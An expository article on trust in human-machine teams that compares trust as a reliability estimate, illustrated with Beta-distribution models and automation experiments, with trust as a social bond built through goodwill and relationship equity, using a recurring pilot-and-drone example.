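# Trust in human-machine teams: a social bond or an estimate of reliability

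## What trust means when people work with machines

Researchers in organisational psychology and in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, use trust to explain why people hand work to some machines but not to others. They study people who share a task with a machine whose work they cannot fully check, such as a ship's crew with an automatic navigation system, plant operators with a process controller, or office staff with AI agents. The researchers disagree about what this trust consists of. Some treat it as an estimate of how likely the machine is to do its job, and others as a bond of goodwill and commitment between members of a team.

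### Teammates and tools

A human-machine team has at least one person and at least one machine, with distinct roles, that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, counts 76 empirical studies that meet a slightly stricter definition, which also requires the machine to have significant agency, or freedom to act on its own.

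A person depends on a tool, but members of a team depend on each other. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* describes four degrees of interdependence, each requiring more coordination than the last. In pooled interdependence, members do separate tasks without interacting. In sequential interdependence, one member waits until another has finished. In reciprocal interdependence, members take turns on parts of the same task. In team interdependence, they work at the same time and may act jointly.

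A teammate also has its own share of the work and some latitude in how to do it. Funke, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, describe this latitude as the ability to observe the environment, act on it and direct one's activity towards goals. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference it makes by comparing two machines on which a pilot's life depends. The pilot treats an advanced autopilot as part of the controls and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily verify, whereas flying with the drone means giving up control in the belief that it will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues think the two cases differ in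 kind, and that close cooperation with the drone calls up social habits that humans evolved for hunting and fighting in groups. They argue for this view but did not measure any pilot's reaction to the two machines.

Autonomy alone does not make people see a machine as a companion. Lyons and colleagues give the example of an automated warehouse cart, which may choose its own goals and steer around people but has no social relationship with them. They also describe Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, which people respond to warmly even though it has no autonomy.

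In workplaces, the distinction between tool and teammate is unclear. Lyons and colleagues report that when researchers asked workers about technologies the workers considered intelligent, about a third called the technology a teammate. Executives seem readier to do so. In a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group, cited by Fortune (2026), 76% of them viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. Yet according to the review *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, people tend to view AI as a subordinate and not as a true teammate. These findings describe how people regard machines and do not establish that the machines meet the definition of a teammate. The same doubt applies to laboratory work. In *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) consider many of the AI team members in experiments to be tools, so it is unclear whether those experiments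 studied teaming.

Some definitions of a team require more than interdependence, a role and some agency. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, note that psychologists define human teams partly by a sense of "us", and they reserve the word "teaming" for the most interdependent collaboration with social bonding added. Adopting that definition partly settles what trust in a team must be, because it makes a bond part of being a team, whereas the less demanding definition leaves the question open.

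### Risk, and two definitions of trust

Suppose a fighter pilot also directs an uncrewed aircraft. She sends it ahead to search a valley for radar vehicles, and she will fly through the valley relying on its report. Researchers call her the trustor, the party who trusts, and the aircraft the trustee. She needs to trust the aircraft because she depends on it, cannot be sure it will find any vehicles that are there, and could lose a great deal if it misses them. She would not need to trust it if she had time to inspect every image herself, or if her route avoided the valley.

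Taking a risk does not always involve trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, give the example of a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain. The farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no identifiable other party to whom the farmer has become vulnerable. The paper's definition of trust covers only a party whom the trustor perceives to act and react with volition. An uncrewed aircraft falls somewhere between the weather and a colleague. Because the definition depends on what the trustor perceives, it could apply to a pilot who perceives volition in a machine that has none.

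The most widely used definition of trust in research on organisations comes from Mayer and colleagues, who describe it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to what someone else does. The trustor expects the other person to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that person. Automation researchers usually use the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could be harmed by it. The agent may be a person or a machine.

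The two definitions describe different states of mind, since one is a willingness to do something and the other is an attitude towards someone. Lee and See distinguish them using a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The pilot believes that the aircraft found the vehicles on most earlier searches and that its camera works well in clear air. These beliefs lead to the attitude that it will help her with this valley. That attitude, along with factors such as her workload and her confidence in her own eyes, leads her to form the intention to let it search while she attends to something else. She then sends it, if nothing prevents her. In this scheme, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do something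 or acting on its output.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, use the same scheme to reconcile the two definitions. Lee and See use "trust" for the attitude, while Mayer and colleagues use it for the intention that follows once the attitude is weighed against perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues describe this weighing as a threshold, with the trustor acting only when trust exceeds the risk perceived in the situation. They count as perceived risk only the gains and losses that have nothing to do with the particular trustee. The pilot may therefore have the same opinion of her uncrewed aircraft on two days, but do the search herself on the second because the valley has better air defences. Wisniewski and colleagues would say that she trusted the aircraft only on the first day, because they keep "trust" for the intention and rename the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". Lee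 and See would say that her trust never changed. Lee and See's usage has an advantage for studying machines, because it separates what she thinks of the aircraft from everything else that went into her decision.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether people rely on a machine is a poor guide to whether they trust it. Suppose a pilot is working with an uncrewed aircraft that is already in a valley when haze comes down. She doubts that its camera can see through the haze, but a missile warning sounds and she has no time to search for herself, so she relies on its report without trusting it. Later the air clears and she trusts the aircraft to search a second valley, but assigning the task would take longer than the few seconds she has, so she searches it herself.

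Whether people use a machine does not always show whether they trust it. Mayer and colleagues point out that a lack of alternatives can lead people to cooperate with someone they do not trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system also tend to prefer manual control, so a person who keeps a task may distrust the machine or may just be confident in her own skill. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that use of a system is a reliable measure of trust only when researchers control for such outside factors.

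Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trusted party that make trust in it warranted, and it can change while trust stays the same. Lee and See recount how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite error when they rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of what the machines could have done for them. Calibration is how closely trust follows capability, and assessing it requires distinguishing the two.

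Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of what the automation can do, and Wisniewski and colleagues use it for a decision not to trust. Neither definition separates doubt about a machine's ability from suspicion that it will act against its user's interests, a difference that matters in a team. A pilot who thinks her uncrewed aircraft detects objects poorly in haze has weak trust in it. A pilot who suspects that an enemy has taken over its data link and is feeding her false reports expects the aircraft to act against her interests, and a better camera would not remove that suspicion. Only the second pilot's attitude should be called distrust. "Undertrust" is a clearer term for trust that is merely lower than the machine's capability warrants.

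### From human relationships to automation

The idea of trusting automation came from research on people. According to Lee and See, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested from 1975 on that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. In the 1980s, Bonnie Muir argued that trust in automation develops in stages similar to those psychologists had described in close relationships, especially romantic ones. In the psychologists' account, a partner first seems predictable, then dependable, and finally one has faith in them.

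Her own later experiments with Neville Moray went against this. Operators showed faith in the automation first, then came to see it as dependable, and finally as predictable. Lee and See plausibly suggest that this happened because the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw how it performed, and people build trust from whatever information they have at the time. On this view, the original order of the stages reflects how people happen to get to know each other, and it need not hold for machines whose purpose is explained in advance.

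A harder problem with applying ideas about human trust to machines is that trust between people depends heavily on loyalty and goodwill. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions that could produce either, only those its designers built into it. A human wingman also knows whether the pilot trusts him and may behave well to keep her trust, while automation of the kind Lee and See reviewed has no such awareness. They concluded that researchers should take care when applying findings about trust between people to machines. The two accounts disagree about how much of what is true of trust between people also holds for machines.

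### Two accounts of one mistake

On the reliability account, trust in a machine is a judgement of how likely it is to do what the person needs. People base that judgement on the machine's record and on what they know of how it works and what its designers meant it to do. Reliability in this sense is more than predictability, since a machine that fails in the same way every time is predictable but unlikely to do what the person needs. This distinction answers an objection from Mayer and colleagues, who point out that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, yet nobody would trust him with bad news. Lee and See's definition fits the account well, though they describe trust as ultimately an affective response, something people feel as well as work out.

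On the bond account, trust is a social tie between team members that rests on goodwill, commitment and shared history. Competence still matters, but Mayer and colleagues also list benevolence and integrity among the grounds of trust. Barber, whom Lee and See quote, had already identified in 1983 both the expectation of competent performance and the expectation that some people have a moral obligation to show special concern for others' interests. Supporters of the bond account hold that a person who works closely with a machine may come to expect something like this concern from it, and that a team works better when its members do.

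The pilot's situation can now serve as a test. Her uncrewed aircraft makes its first mistake with her when it reports that the valley is clear, although a radar vehicle is parked under trees at the far end. Her own warning receiver picks up the vehicle, and she turns away in time.

On the reliability account, she has to estimate how likely the next mistake is. If the aircraft missed nothing in fifty earlier searches, its record is now one miss in fifty-one, or about 2%. The chance of a miss in the next valley may be higher if that valley also has trees. A message of regret from the aircraft should not change her estimate unless it also includes information about the cause.

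On the bond account, she has to deal with the mistake's effect on the working relationship. She put herself in danger because she relied on a report that was wrong. Their shared history of fifty good searches may make her more willing to excuse the miss, and a message of regret could help repair the damage even if it contained no new information about the camera.

The two accounts make the most clearly different predictions if the squadron then gives her another aircraft of the same type, with the same software and an equally good record under another pilot. If her trust was an estimate of reliability, nearly all of it should transfer to the new aircraft, because nothing that bears on the probability of a miss has changed. If it was a bond, much of it should not transfer, since she has never flown with the new aircraft.

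## Trust as an estimate of reliability

On the reliability account, the pilot's trust in her new aircraft is her estimate of how often it will report a valley correctly. She has an estimate before they first fly together, and she raises or lowers it whenever she can check a report. Before each valley, she compares her current estimate with her own chances of finding the vehicles, considers the effort of searching, and either sends the aircraft or looks for herself.

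### Where the first estimate comes from

In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir distinguish three layers of trust in automation. Dispositional trust depends on a person's personality, background and general attitudes. Situational trust depends on the setting, including factors such as the difficulty of the task and the operator's workload. Learned trust depends on the machine's behaviour, its reliability and how easily people can see what it is doing.

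Before the first flight, the pilot has little to go on except her disposition and what other people tell her. Hearsay can matter a good deal. Lee and See describe an experiment on warning systems in which false alarms made people slower to respond, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this slowing.

A person's general tendency to trust should matter less as the machine's record grows, and Lee and See report that it does, at least in trust between people. But its effect can last for some time. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) gave 75 people an automated aid for a 40-trial memory test. People with a stronger general tendency to trust machines trusted the aid more at the end. The tendency had no detectable effect on how much a single success or failure changed their trust, which suggests that it influenced their initial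 trust more than how they learned from experience.

The situational layer fits the account less well. Haze makes the aircraft worse at finding vehicles, so it should lower the pilot's estimate. A heavy workload only makes searching by hand harder, so on a strict reading of the account it should not affect her trust.

### What counts as evidence

Lee and See sort the evidence into three kinds, which Lee and Neville Moray worked out in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. For the pilot, performance is the aircraft's record of correct reports. Process might be that its software recognises vehicles by their outlines, and purpose might be that its makers built it for open desert.

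Each kind of evidence supports inferences about the others. If the pilot knows that the software looks for outlines, she can expect it to do badly under trees before it has missed anything there. Lee and See argue that trust is sturdier when it rests on more than one kind of evidence, which may be why a fault only sometimes destroys trust in automation.

The purpose a machine was built for helps people estimate how reliable it will be. An aircraft built for deserts, for example, may perform poorly over forest. Lee and See match purpose with benevolence in human relationships, so a supporter of the bond account might claim it as evidence of goodwill, but a pilot can use it to estimate reliability without assuming that anyone had goodwill toward her.

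It is uncertain how much process and purpose add in practice. Lee and Moray had operators of a simulated plant rate their trust on separate scales for the three kinds of evidence. Changes in the plant's performance mainly affected the performance ratings, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most, which gives some support for the distinction. Lewis, Sycara and Walker are more sceptical. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, they point out that the evidence for anything beyond performance has mostly been correlations between questionnaire answers and use of the automation.

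Lee and See describe three processes by which people turn evidence into trust. In the analytic process, the pilot works out the odds from what she knows. In the analogical process, she judges by category, perhaps trusting the aircraft because its type has a good reputation. In the affective process, she relies on feeling, as when a report that contradicts her expectations makes her uneasy before she can say why. Lee and See consider feeling the strongest influence of the three, and note that experts seldom calculate consciously when making decisions.

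Trust can be an estimate even if people mostly feel it, because feelings can track probabilities. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which healthy participants showed a physical stress response to risky choices, and began to avoid them, before they recognised the risk. Their unease reflected the losses they had experienced. The reliability account is about what trust represents, so it is compatible with people reaching the estimate without arithmetic. Feelings become misleading when they respond to things that carry no information about performance. Lee and See warn, for example, that polite software could lead people to overestimate what it can do.

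### A model of the estimate

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn the account into a model that predicts trust from a machine's record. They use a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. Roughly, α stands for the evidence of success and β for the evidence of failure. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

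trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds s to α, and each failure adds f to β. The model therefore uses four numbers to describe a person: the starting values of α and β, and the weights s and f.

In the simplest case both weights are 1, so the person just counts successes and failures. Suppose the pilot knows nothing about her new aircraft and considers every success rate equally likely, which is a uniform prior with α and β both equal to 1. After 18 correct reports and 2 wrong ones, α is 19 and β is 3, so her estimate is 19/22, or 0.864. This is slightly below the raw rate of 0.90 because the starting estimate of one half still has some influence after 20 reports. The distribution is still wide, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.80 or 0.93.

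Guo and Yang tested the model on data from a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, which gave them a reason to depend on the drones' automatic alerts. The alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each of 39 participants, the model used the first ten ratings and then one rating in every ten to predict the rest. Its starting assumptions came from the other 38 participants' data.

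Guo and Yang's model had a root-mean-square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an earlier model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for one called Optimo. Guo and Yang had modified the other two models to use only the drones' record, without the operators' behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate they would be with all their usual inputs. The accuracy of Guo and Yang's model also came partly from asking people for ratings, and its error rose to 0.085 with one rating every 25 trials instead of every ten.

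The model fitted most participants but not all. Guo and Yang call some of the others "oscillators", because their trust fluctuated in ways the drones' record did not explain. Another group, the "disbelievers", reported very low trust almost throughout. Their ratings could reflect a firm, low initial estimate of the drones' reliability, or an attitude that wasn't based on any estimate.

### From the estimate to a choice

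Guo and Yang's model stops at trust. To get to reliance, the pilot has to compare what she can expect from sending the aircraft with what she can expect from searching herself. Let p be her estimate of the aircraft's success rate and q her own success rate. A correct search brings a gain G, a wrong one brings a loss L, and searching herself costs w in time and attention. On average, sending the aircraft is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Searching herself is worth qG − (1 − q)L − w. Sending the aircraft is the better choice when

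p > q − w/(G + L)

The last term is how much worse than the pilot the aircraft can be and still be worth sending. If she finds vehicles 90% of the time, the search costs 1, and the gain and loss are both 10, the margin is 1/20, so the threshold is 85%.

| Situation | Estimate p | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 successes, 2 failures | 0.864 | 0.85 | Send the aircraft |
| A third failure | 0.826 | 0.85 | Search herself |
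| Four successes after the third failure | 0.852 | 0.85 | Send the aircraft |
| 18 successes, 2 failures, with gain and loss both 100 | 0.864 | 0.895 | Search herself |
| A third failure, but searching costs 3 | 0.826 | 0.75 | Send the aircraft |

When the estimate is close to the threshold, a single report, higher stakes or a heavier workload can change the decision. Consistent with the effect of higher stakes, Lewis and colleagues review findings that people are more reluctant to use automation when bad consequences are more likely, and that after losing trust they take longer to go back to it if the risk is high.

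The formula assumes that the pilot finds out whether each report was right. Guo and Yang's model also assumes this, since it treats performance as either a success or a failure that is known immediately. But a pilot who avoids a valley because the aircraft reported a radar vehicle may never learn whether the vehicle was there.

### The pasteurisation experiments

Much of the early evidence on trust and reliance comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. In Lee and Moray's 1992 version, operators ran two pumps and a heater, and could leave each on automatic or control it by hand. According to Yang and colleagues, operators did ten practice trials and then 50 more over three days, rating their trust after every trial. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell steeply after each failure.

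Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that both brief and continuing faults affected trust gradually, over several trials. According to Lewis and colleagues, when faults continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials and then slowly recovered, even though the faults had not stopped. Lee and See attribute the recovery to operators coming to understand the fault and learning to work around it.

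Neither the lag nor this recovery appears in the simple Beta model, where a failure has its full effect immediately and a run of failures can only push trust further down. Lee and Moray's own model handles the lag better, because it makes trust depend on its previous level as well as on current performance and faults. The recovery raises a separate question about what the operators were estimating. An estimate of how often the pump worked properly should have kept falling, but the recovery makes sense if they were estimating how well they could run the plant with that pump, knowing what was wrong with it. Experiments by Muir and Moray support this reading, since a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant fault, which an operator can compensate for.

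In these experiments, operators who lost trust in a faulty controller did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A fault in one pump is little evidence of a fault in the next. The finding is consistent with the earlier prediction that the pilot's trust should carry over to a second aircraft of the same type, because the two aircraft run the same software, and a weakness in one is probably a weakness in the other.

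Muir and Moray's finding that faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first has held up less well. When researchers later repeated their procedure with undergraduates, ratings of dependability were the best predictor from beginning to end.

Lee's second experiment added operators' confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. These percentages do not measure the effect of trust alone, since they include the individual biases, which Lee found to match operators' general attitudes towards automation. His third experiment produced a similar result with different faults. Operators preferred manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, which is the pilot's rule with w set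 to zero, so that only p and q matter.

The rule may not apply everywhere. Lewis and colleagues report that later work with a higher level of automation did not reproduce it, and *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* calls the research behind the rule a small body of work.

Trust also affects how much operators see of a machine's performance. Muir and Moray found in *Trust in automation. Part II* that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it, and Lee's fourth experiment found that operators watched untrusted controllers more often. An operator who rarely looks at a trusted machine may miss its occasional faults and so go on trusting it, while one who has stopped using a machine may never see it improve. If the pilot leaves her aircraft on the ground after the third failure, her estimate will stay at 0.826, but if it keeps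 searching alongside her, four correct reports will be enough to bring it back into use.

Whether she has that option depends on the kind of machine. Lee and See point out that people can watch an information-gathering system without relying on it, but can't judge a pump controller until it is running the pump. They suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover when the plant's automation became more reliable. It could also explain why people with nearly the same initial trust end up with very different levels of trust. A pilot whose trust starts just above the threshold sends the aircraft and learns what it can do, while one whose trust starts just below it may never find out.

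### Newer models of repeated interaction

Guo and Yang's model has one person and one source of evidence. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams with several people and several robots, adds a second source, teammates' reports. If a colleague trusts a robot more than the pilot does, the pilot's α rises in proportion to the gap multiplied by her trust in the colleague. Suppose her own trust in the robot is 0.6, her colleague's is 0.9, and she trusts the colleague at 0.8. The model multiplies the gap of 0.3 by 0.8 to get 0.24, then multiplies that by a weight for indirect experience. An aircraft's good record with another pilot can therefore raise her trust in it before she has flown with it, as long as she trusts that pilot.

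*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) addresses the more basic question of whether people revise their estimates after every trial. It examines 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be correct in future.

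Biswas and colleagues compared these reports with a Beta model that allows for how firmly a person holds the starting belief. The model treats that belief as worth N earlier trials:

estimate = (N × starting belief + successes) / (N + number of trials)

The pilot's uniform prior has a starting belief of 50% and an N of 2. Someone whose estimate would drop from 80% to 70% after one mistake is giving their starting belief the weight of seven trials.

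On average, reported beliefs moved about half as far as this benchmark. But 67.3% of the reports did not change, and the rest moved by close to the benchmark amount, with a slope of 0.949 where 1 would be a perfect match. Biswas and colleagues caution that this does not prove near-ideal learning, since they selected those trials because the report had changed. An unchanged report is also hard to interpret, because one more success would raise the pilot's estimate only from 0.864 to 0.870, and someone giving round numbers on a scale of 0 to 100 might reasonably give the same number again.

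The more an answer surprised people, the more likely they were to change their reported trust. Someone who expects the AI to be right 90% of the time is only slightly surprised by a correct answer but very surprised by a wrong one. Many people may therefore keep a fixed estimate until something contradicts it. If so, the smooth curves of the Beta model describe the average across people better than they describe an individual.

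*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models trust as part of a whole team's work. Simulated people adjust their trust after a robot succeeds or fails, by amounts that depend on their traits and on how transparent the robot is. Trust affects their willingness to work with the robot, and a growing workload causes stress, which harms their own performance. In the pilot's case, taking back every search might tire her until her success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Her threshold would then drop to 0.80, and an aircraft with an estimate of 0.826 would be worth sending again. The simulation can show what follows from such assumptions, but not whether people behave that way. Like Guo and Yang's model, it keeps the robot's reliability fixed.

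### Why failures count for more

Failures seem to affect trust more than successes do, although the two should count equally as evidence if trust is an estimate. In each trial of Yang and colleagues' experiment, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's advice, and then gave a final answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, wrong advice lowered their trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, while correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

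Much of this difference could come from arithmetic. The pilot weights successes and failures equally, yet after 18 successes and 2 failures, one more failure would lower her estimate by 0.038 and one more success would raise it by only 0.006. She already expects a success, so she learns little from one. With equal weights, the drop is α/β times the rise, a ratio that approaches four for a machine that is right 80% of the time. The aid in the experiment was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In the two comparisons that differed only in whether the advice was correct, the drops were about 2.6 and 3.1 times the rises, and ratios of that size aren't evidence that anyone was overreacting.

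The weights in Guo and Yang's model are better evidence of a bias, because they separate how much a failure counts from how surprising it was. For most participants, the weight on a failure, f, was larger than the weight on a success, s. With the values Guo and Yang use to illustrate the model, s = 20 and f = 50, trust in a machine that works 90% of the time settles at 18/23, or 0.78, however long the person uses it. Caution about serious failures doesn't justify the larger f, because the loss from a failure is already in the pilot's threshold, as L, and putting it into the estimate as well counts it twice.

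Two other results don't fit the account well. When participants had first chosen correctly, wrong advice lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they ended with the wrong answer but by 3.7 if they ended with the right one, even though the advice was equally wrong in both cases. Perhaps participants who followed the advice had trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose, but the experiment can't settle this. Correct advice also raised trust more when the participant's own first choice had been wrong, which suggests that people don't separate p and q as fully as the formula does.

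Yang and colleagues conclude that people are only partly rational when they adjust their trust. This is compatible with the reliability account, because a biased estimate is still an estimate. But if supporters of that account called every departure from the evidence a bias, no result could ever count against it. Supporters of the bond account instead say that people forgive some failures because of relationship equity, the goodwill that team members have built up beforehand.

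### When the past is a poor guide

A software update can change a machine's ability, which makes its past record out of date. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability is constant. An estimate based on all past trials will be too low for a machine that has improved and too high for one that has got worse.

People do not necessarily correct for this. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had participants identify the dominant colour in a display with the help of automated recommendations, whose reliability rose or fell over 300 trials. *most people dont trust automation*, a blog post about what appears to be the same work, reports that users' trust continued to fall when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. No choice of weights in the Beta model can reproduce this. In that model, every success raises trust, so trust must rise once nearly every recommendation is correct.

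Defenders of the account can answer the general point, because performance is only one kind of evidence. A pilot who learns that her aircraft has new software has evidence about process, and can give its old record less weight. In the terms of Biswas and colleagues, she keeps her estimate of 0.864 but lowers N, perhaps from 22 to 4. One failure would then lower her estimate to 0.69 instead of 0.826, and one success would raise it to 0.89. She would learn quickly about the new version while still using what she knew from the old one.

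That is how she ought to reason, but it does not explain why some participants' trust kept falling. First impressions may be part of the reason. Lee and See cite evidence that people trust a system less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves, and that trust is more resilient when reliability starts high and then declines. But Lewis and colleagues mention evidence that only the most recent experiences affect trust. The two findings come from different tasks, and nobody has yet worked out when each applies.

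### Whether the word adds anything

The economist Oliver Williamson raised a more fundamental objection in 1993. Lee and See cite him for the view that trust in commerce is part of a rational analysis of risk, but he concluded that this makes the word "trust" redundant. If a firm deals with a supplier because the expected gains exceed the expected losses, calling this trust adds nothing to the calculation. Williamson wanted to keep the word for personal relationships in which people do not calculate. In the pilot's case, the objection is that p, q, w, G and L already account for everything she does.

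Lewis and colleagues suggest that trust should be included in an account of how a machine's performance affects a person's use of it only if it improves predictions of that use. This requires trust to depend on something besides performance, and to some extent it does. Guo and Yang's participants reacted differently to the drones' successes and failures, and Lee's operators used the same controllers to different degrees. Knowing a machine's reliability isn't enough to predict what a particular person will do. The person's estimate of that reliability is a separate quantity and can be wrong.

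Williamson could accept all of this and still ask why anyone should call that estimate trust, when "perceived reliability" would describe it without suggesting a friendship. Critics of the field have made a similar complaint, calling trust in automation an unfalsifiable "folk model". Comparing people's ratings of trust and reliability would test whether the two terms are interchangeable. Participants in the drone experiment rated the drones' reliability and their trust in them separately after every trial, although Guo and Yang used only the trust ratings. If the two ratings rose and fell together, the reliability account could replace "trust" with "perceived reliability" and lose no meaning. If they diverged, trust would include something that the estimate leaves out, and defenders of the account would have to identify it.

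## Trust as a social bond between team members

Supporters of the bond account think trust includes goodwill, which an estimate of reliability leaves out. Two team members build goodwill by helping each other, and each then expects the other to help again when it matters. The idea comes from research on human colleagues, so it may not apply to a pilot working with an uncrewed aircraft.

### Two kinds of trust between colleagues

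McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, studied trust among 194 managers and professionals. He distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability, from affect-based trust, which rests on mutual care and concern. For example, a manager may trust an accountant she dislikes to get the figures right, and trust an old friend in sales to look out for her even though his forecasts are usually wrong.

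McAllister also separated two reasons for watching a colleague. People who doubt a colleague's work may check it to keep control, while people who care about a colleague may watch to see whether he needs help. In the pasteurisation experiments, operators watched a controller more closely when they trusted it less, but between colleagues close attention can also be a sign of a strong bond.

McAllister concluded that the two kinds of trust are empirically distinct. Legood and colleagues disputed this in a 2023 critical review and meta-analysis. They advise researchers not to use his definitions or scales, because these do not separate the two well enough. If questions meant to measure affection also measure beliefs about how a colleague behaves, researchers cannot tell from the answers what affection contributes.

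There is also evidence that the two kinds of trust have different effects. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* reports that high cognition-based trust could mostly substitute for high affect-based trust in people's intention to rely on someone, but not in their intention to disclose things to them. A pilot might rely on a wingman with an excellent record whatever she felt about him personally, but admit that she slept badly only to a wingman who cares about her. Admitting it helps because a wingman who knows she is tired can watch for her mistakes.

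Mayer and colleagues divide the grounds of trust differently, into ability, benevolence and integrity. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust* that ability means skill in a particular domain and integrity means keeping to principles the trustor shares. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do the trustor good. Mayer and colleagues' example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being obliged or paid to do so.

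The reliability account easily explains why ability matters to trust. It explains integrity almost as easily, since a colleague who keeps his word is easier to predict. Benevolence is harder to explain this way. A record of past performance covers situations that have already come up, but a pilot who believes her wingman wants her to come home safely also has some idea of what he will do in an emergency that neither of them has trained for.

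### How a bond forms

A bond usually starts with someone taking a small risk. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which good teamwork depended less on technical capability than on whether members could show vulnerability in casual conversation. For example, a new pilot might tell her wingman that she finds night landings hard, which he could use against her. If he helps her practise instead, she has reason to confide in him again, and he may admit to a weakness of his own.

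Psychologists who study close relationships pay special attention to strain tests, situations in which one person can help another only by making a sacrifice, because help that requires no sacrifice reveals little about the helper. *Psychological foundations of trust* (2007) reviews research on couples that includes this idea. Shallcross and Simpson, in *Trust and Responsiveness in Strain-Test Situations*, created such situations for 92 couples. Each partner named something they really wanted to do that would require the greatest sacrifice from the other, and the couple then discussed it on video. In a work team, a member may have to give up time or equipment to help another. According to the National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a member who helps anyway passes the test, which strengthens trust.

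An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the sacrifice matters. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that her wingman cares about her. A caring wingman would do her a small favour 95% of the time, and an indifferent one would do it 85% of the time out of politeness. If he does the favour, she should raise her estimate only to about 53%. Now suppose that helping her means giving up his leave, which a caring wingman would do 80% of the time and an indifferent one 20% of the time. If he gives it up, she should raise her estimate from 50% to 80%.

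A supporter of the reliability account could accept all of this, because the pilot is still estimating a probability. But that estimate does not include her gratitude. After her wingman has given up his leave for her, she may be more willing to make a sacrifice for him and slower to blame him for his mistakes. On the bond account, these changes are part of trusting him.

### Relationship equity after the third failure

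de Visser and colleagues extend this idea to machines. They define relationship equity as an emotional resource that predicts the goodwill between two team members, either of whom may be a robot. Helpful or friendly acts add to it and harmful ones reduce it. They compare it to a bank balance, and expect a large one to absorb a breach of trust that would shake a relationship with a small one.

The method behind the comparison comes from John Gottman's research on couples. Researchers count the positive and negative things partners express, and plot the running total of positives minus negatives. Couples whose line keeps rising tend to do better. De Visser and colleagues cite studies in which the balance of positive and negative behaviour also predicted how well work teams performed. They suggest measuring relationship equity as the area under the running-total line.

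The aircraft's third failure, after 18 correct reports and 2 wrong ones, took the pilot's estimate of its reliability below her threshold, so on the reliability account she should search the next valley herself. De Visser and colleagues give no weights for equity, but suppose for illustration that each correct report adds one point and each wrong one subtracts one. The third failure lowers the balance from 16 to 15. With most of her goodwill intact, she may blame the miss on an unusually difficult valley and send the aircraft into the next one. If the balance had been close to zero, she might have taken the same miss as proof that the aircraft was no good.

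The area under the line also depends on when the failures happened. After 20 reports, the area is 132 if the aircraft's two failures were its first two reports, and 204 if they were its last two. The simple Beta model gives 0.864 in both cases. Relationship equity therefore gives lasting weight to a bad start, which fits Lee and See's evidence that people continue to trust a system less if it was unreliable at first.

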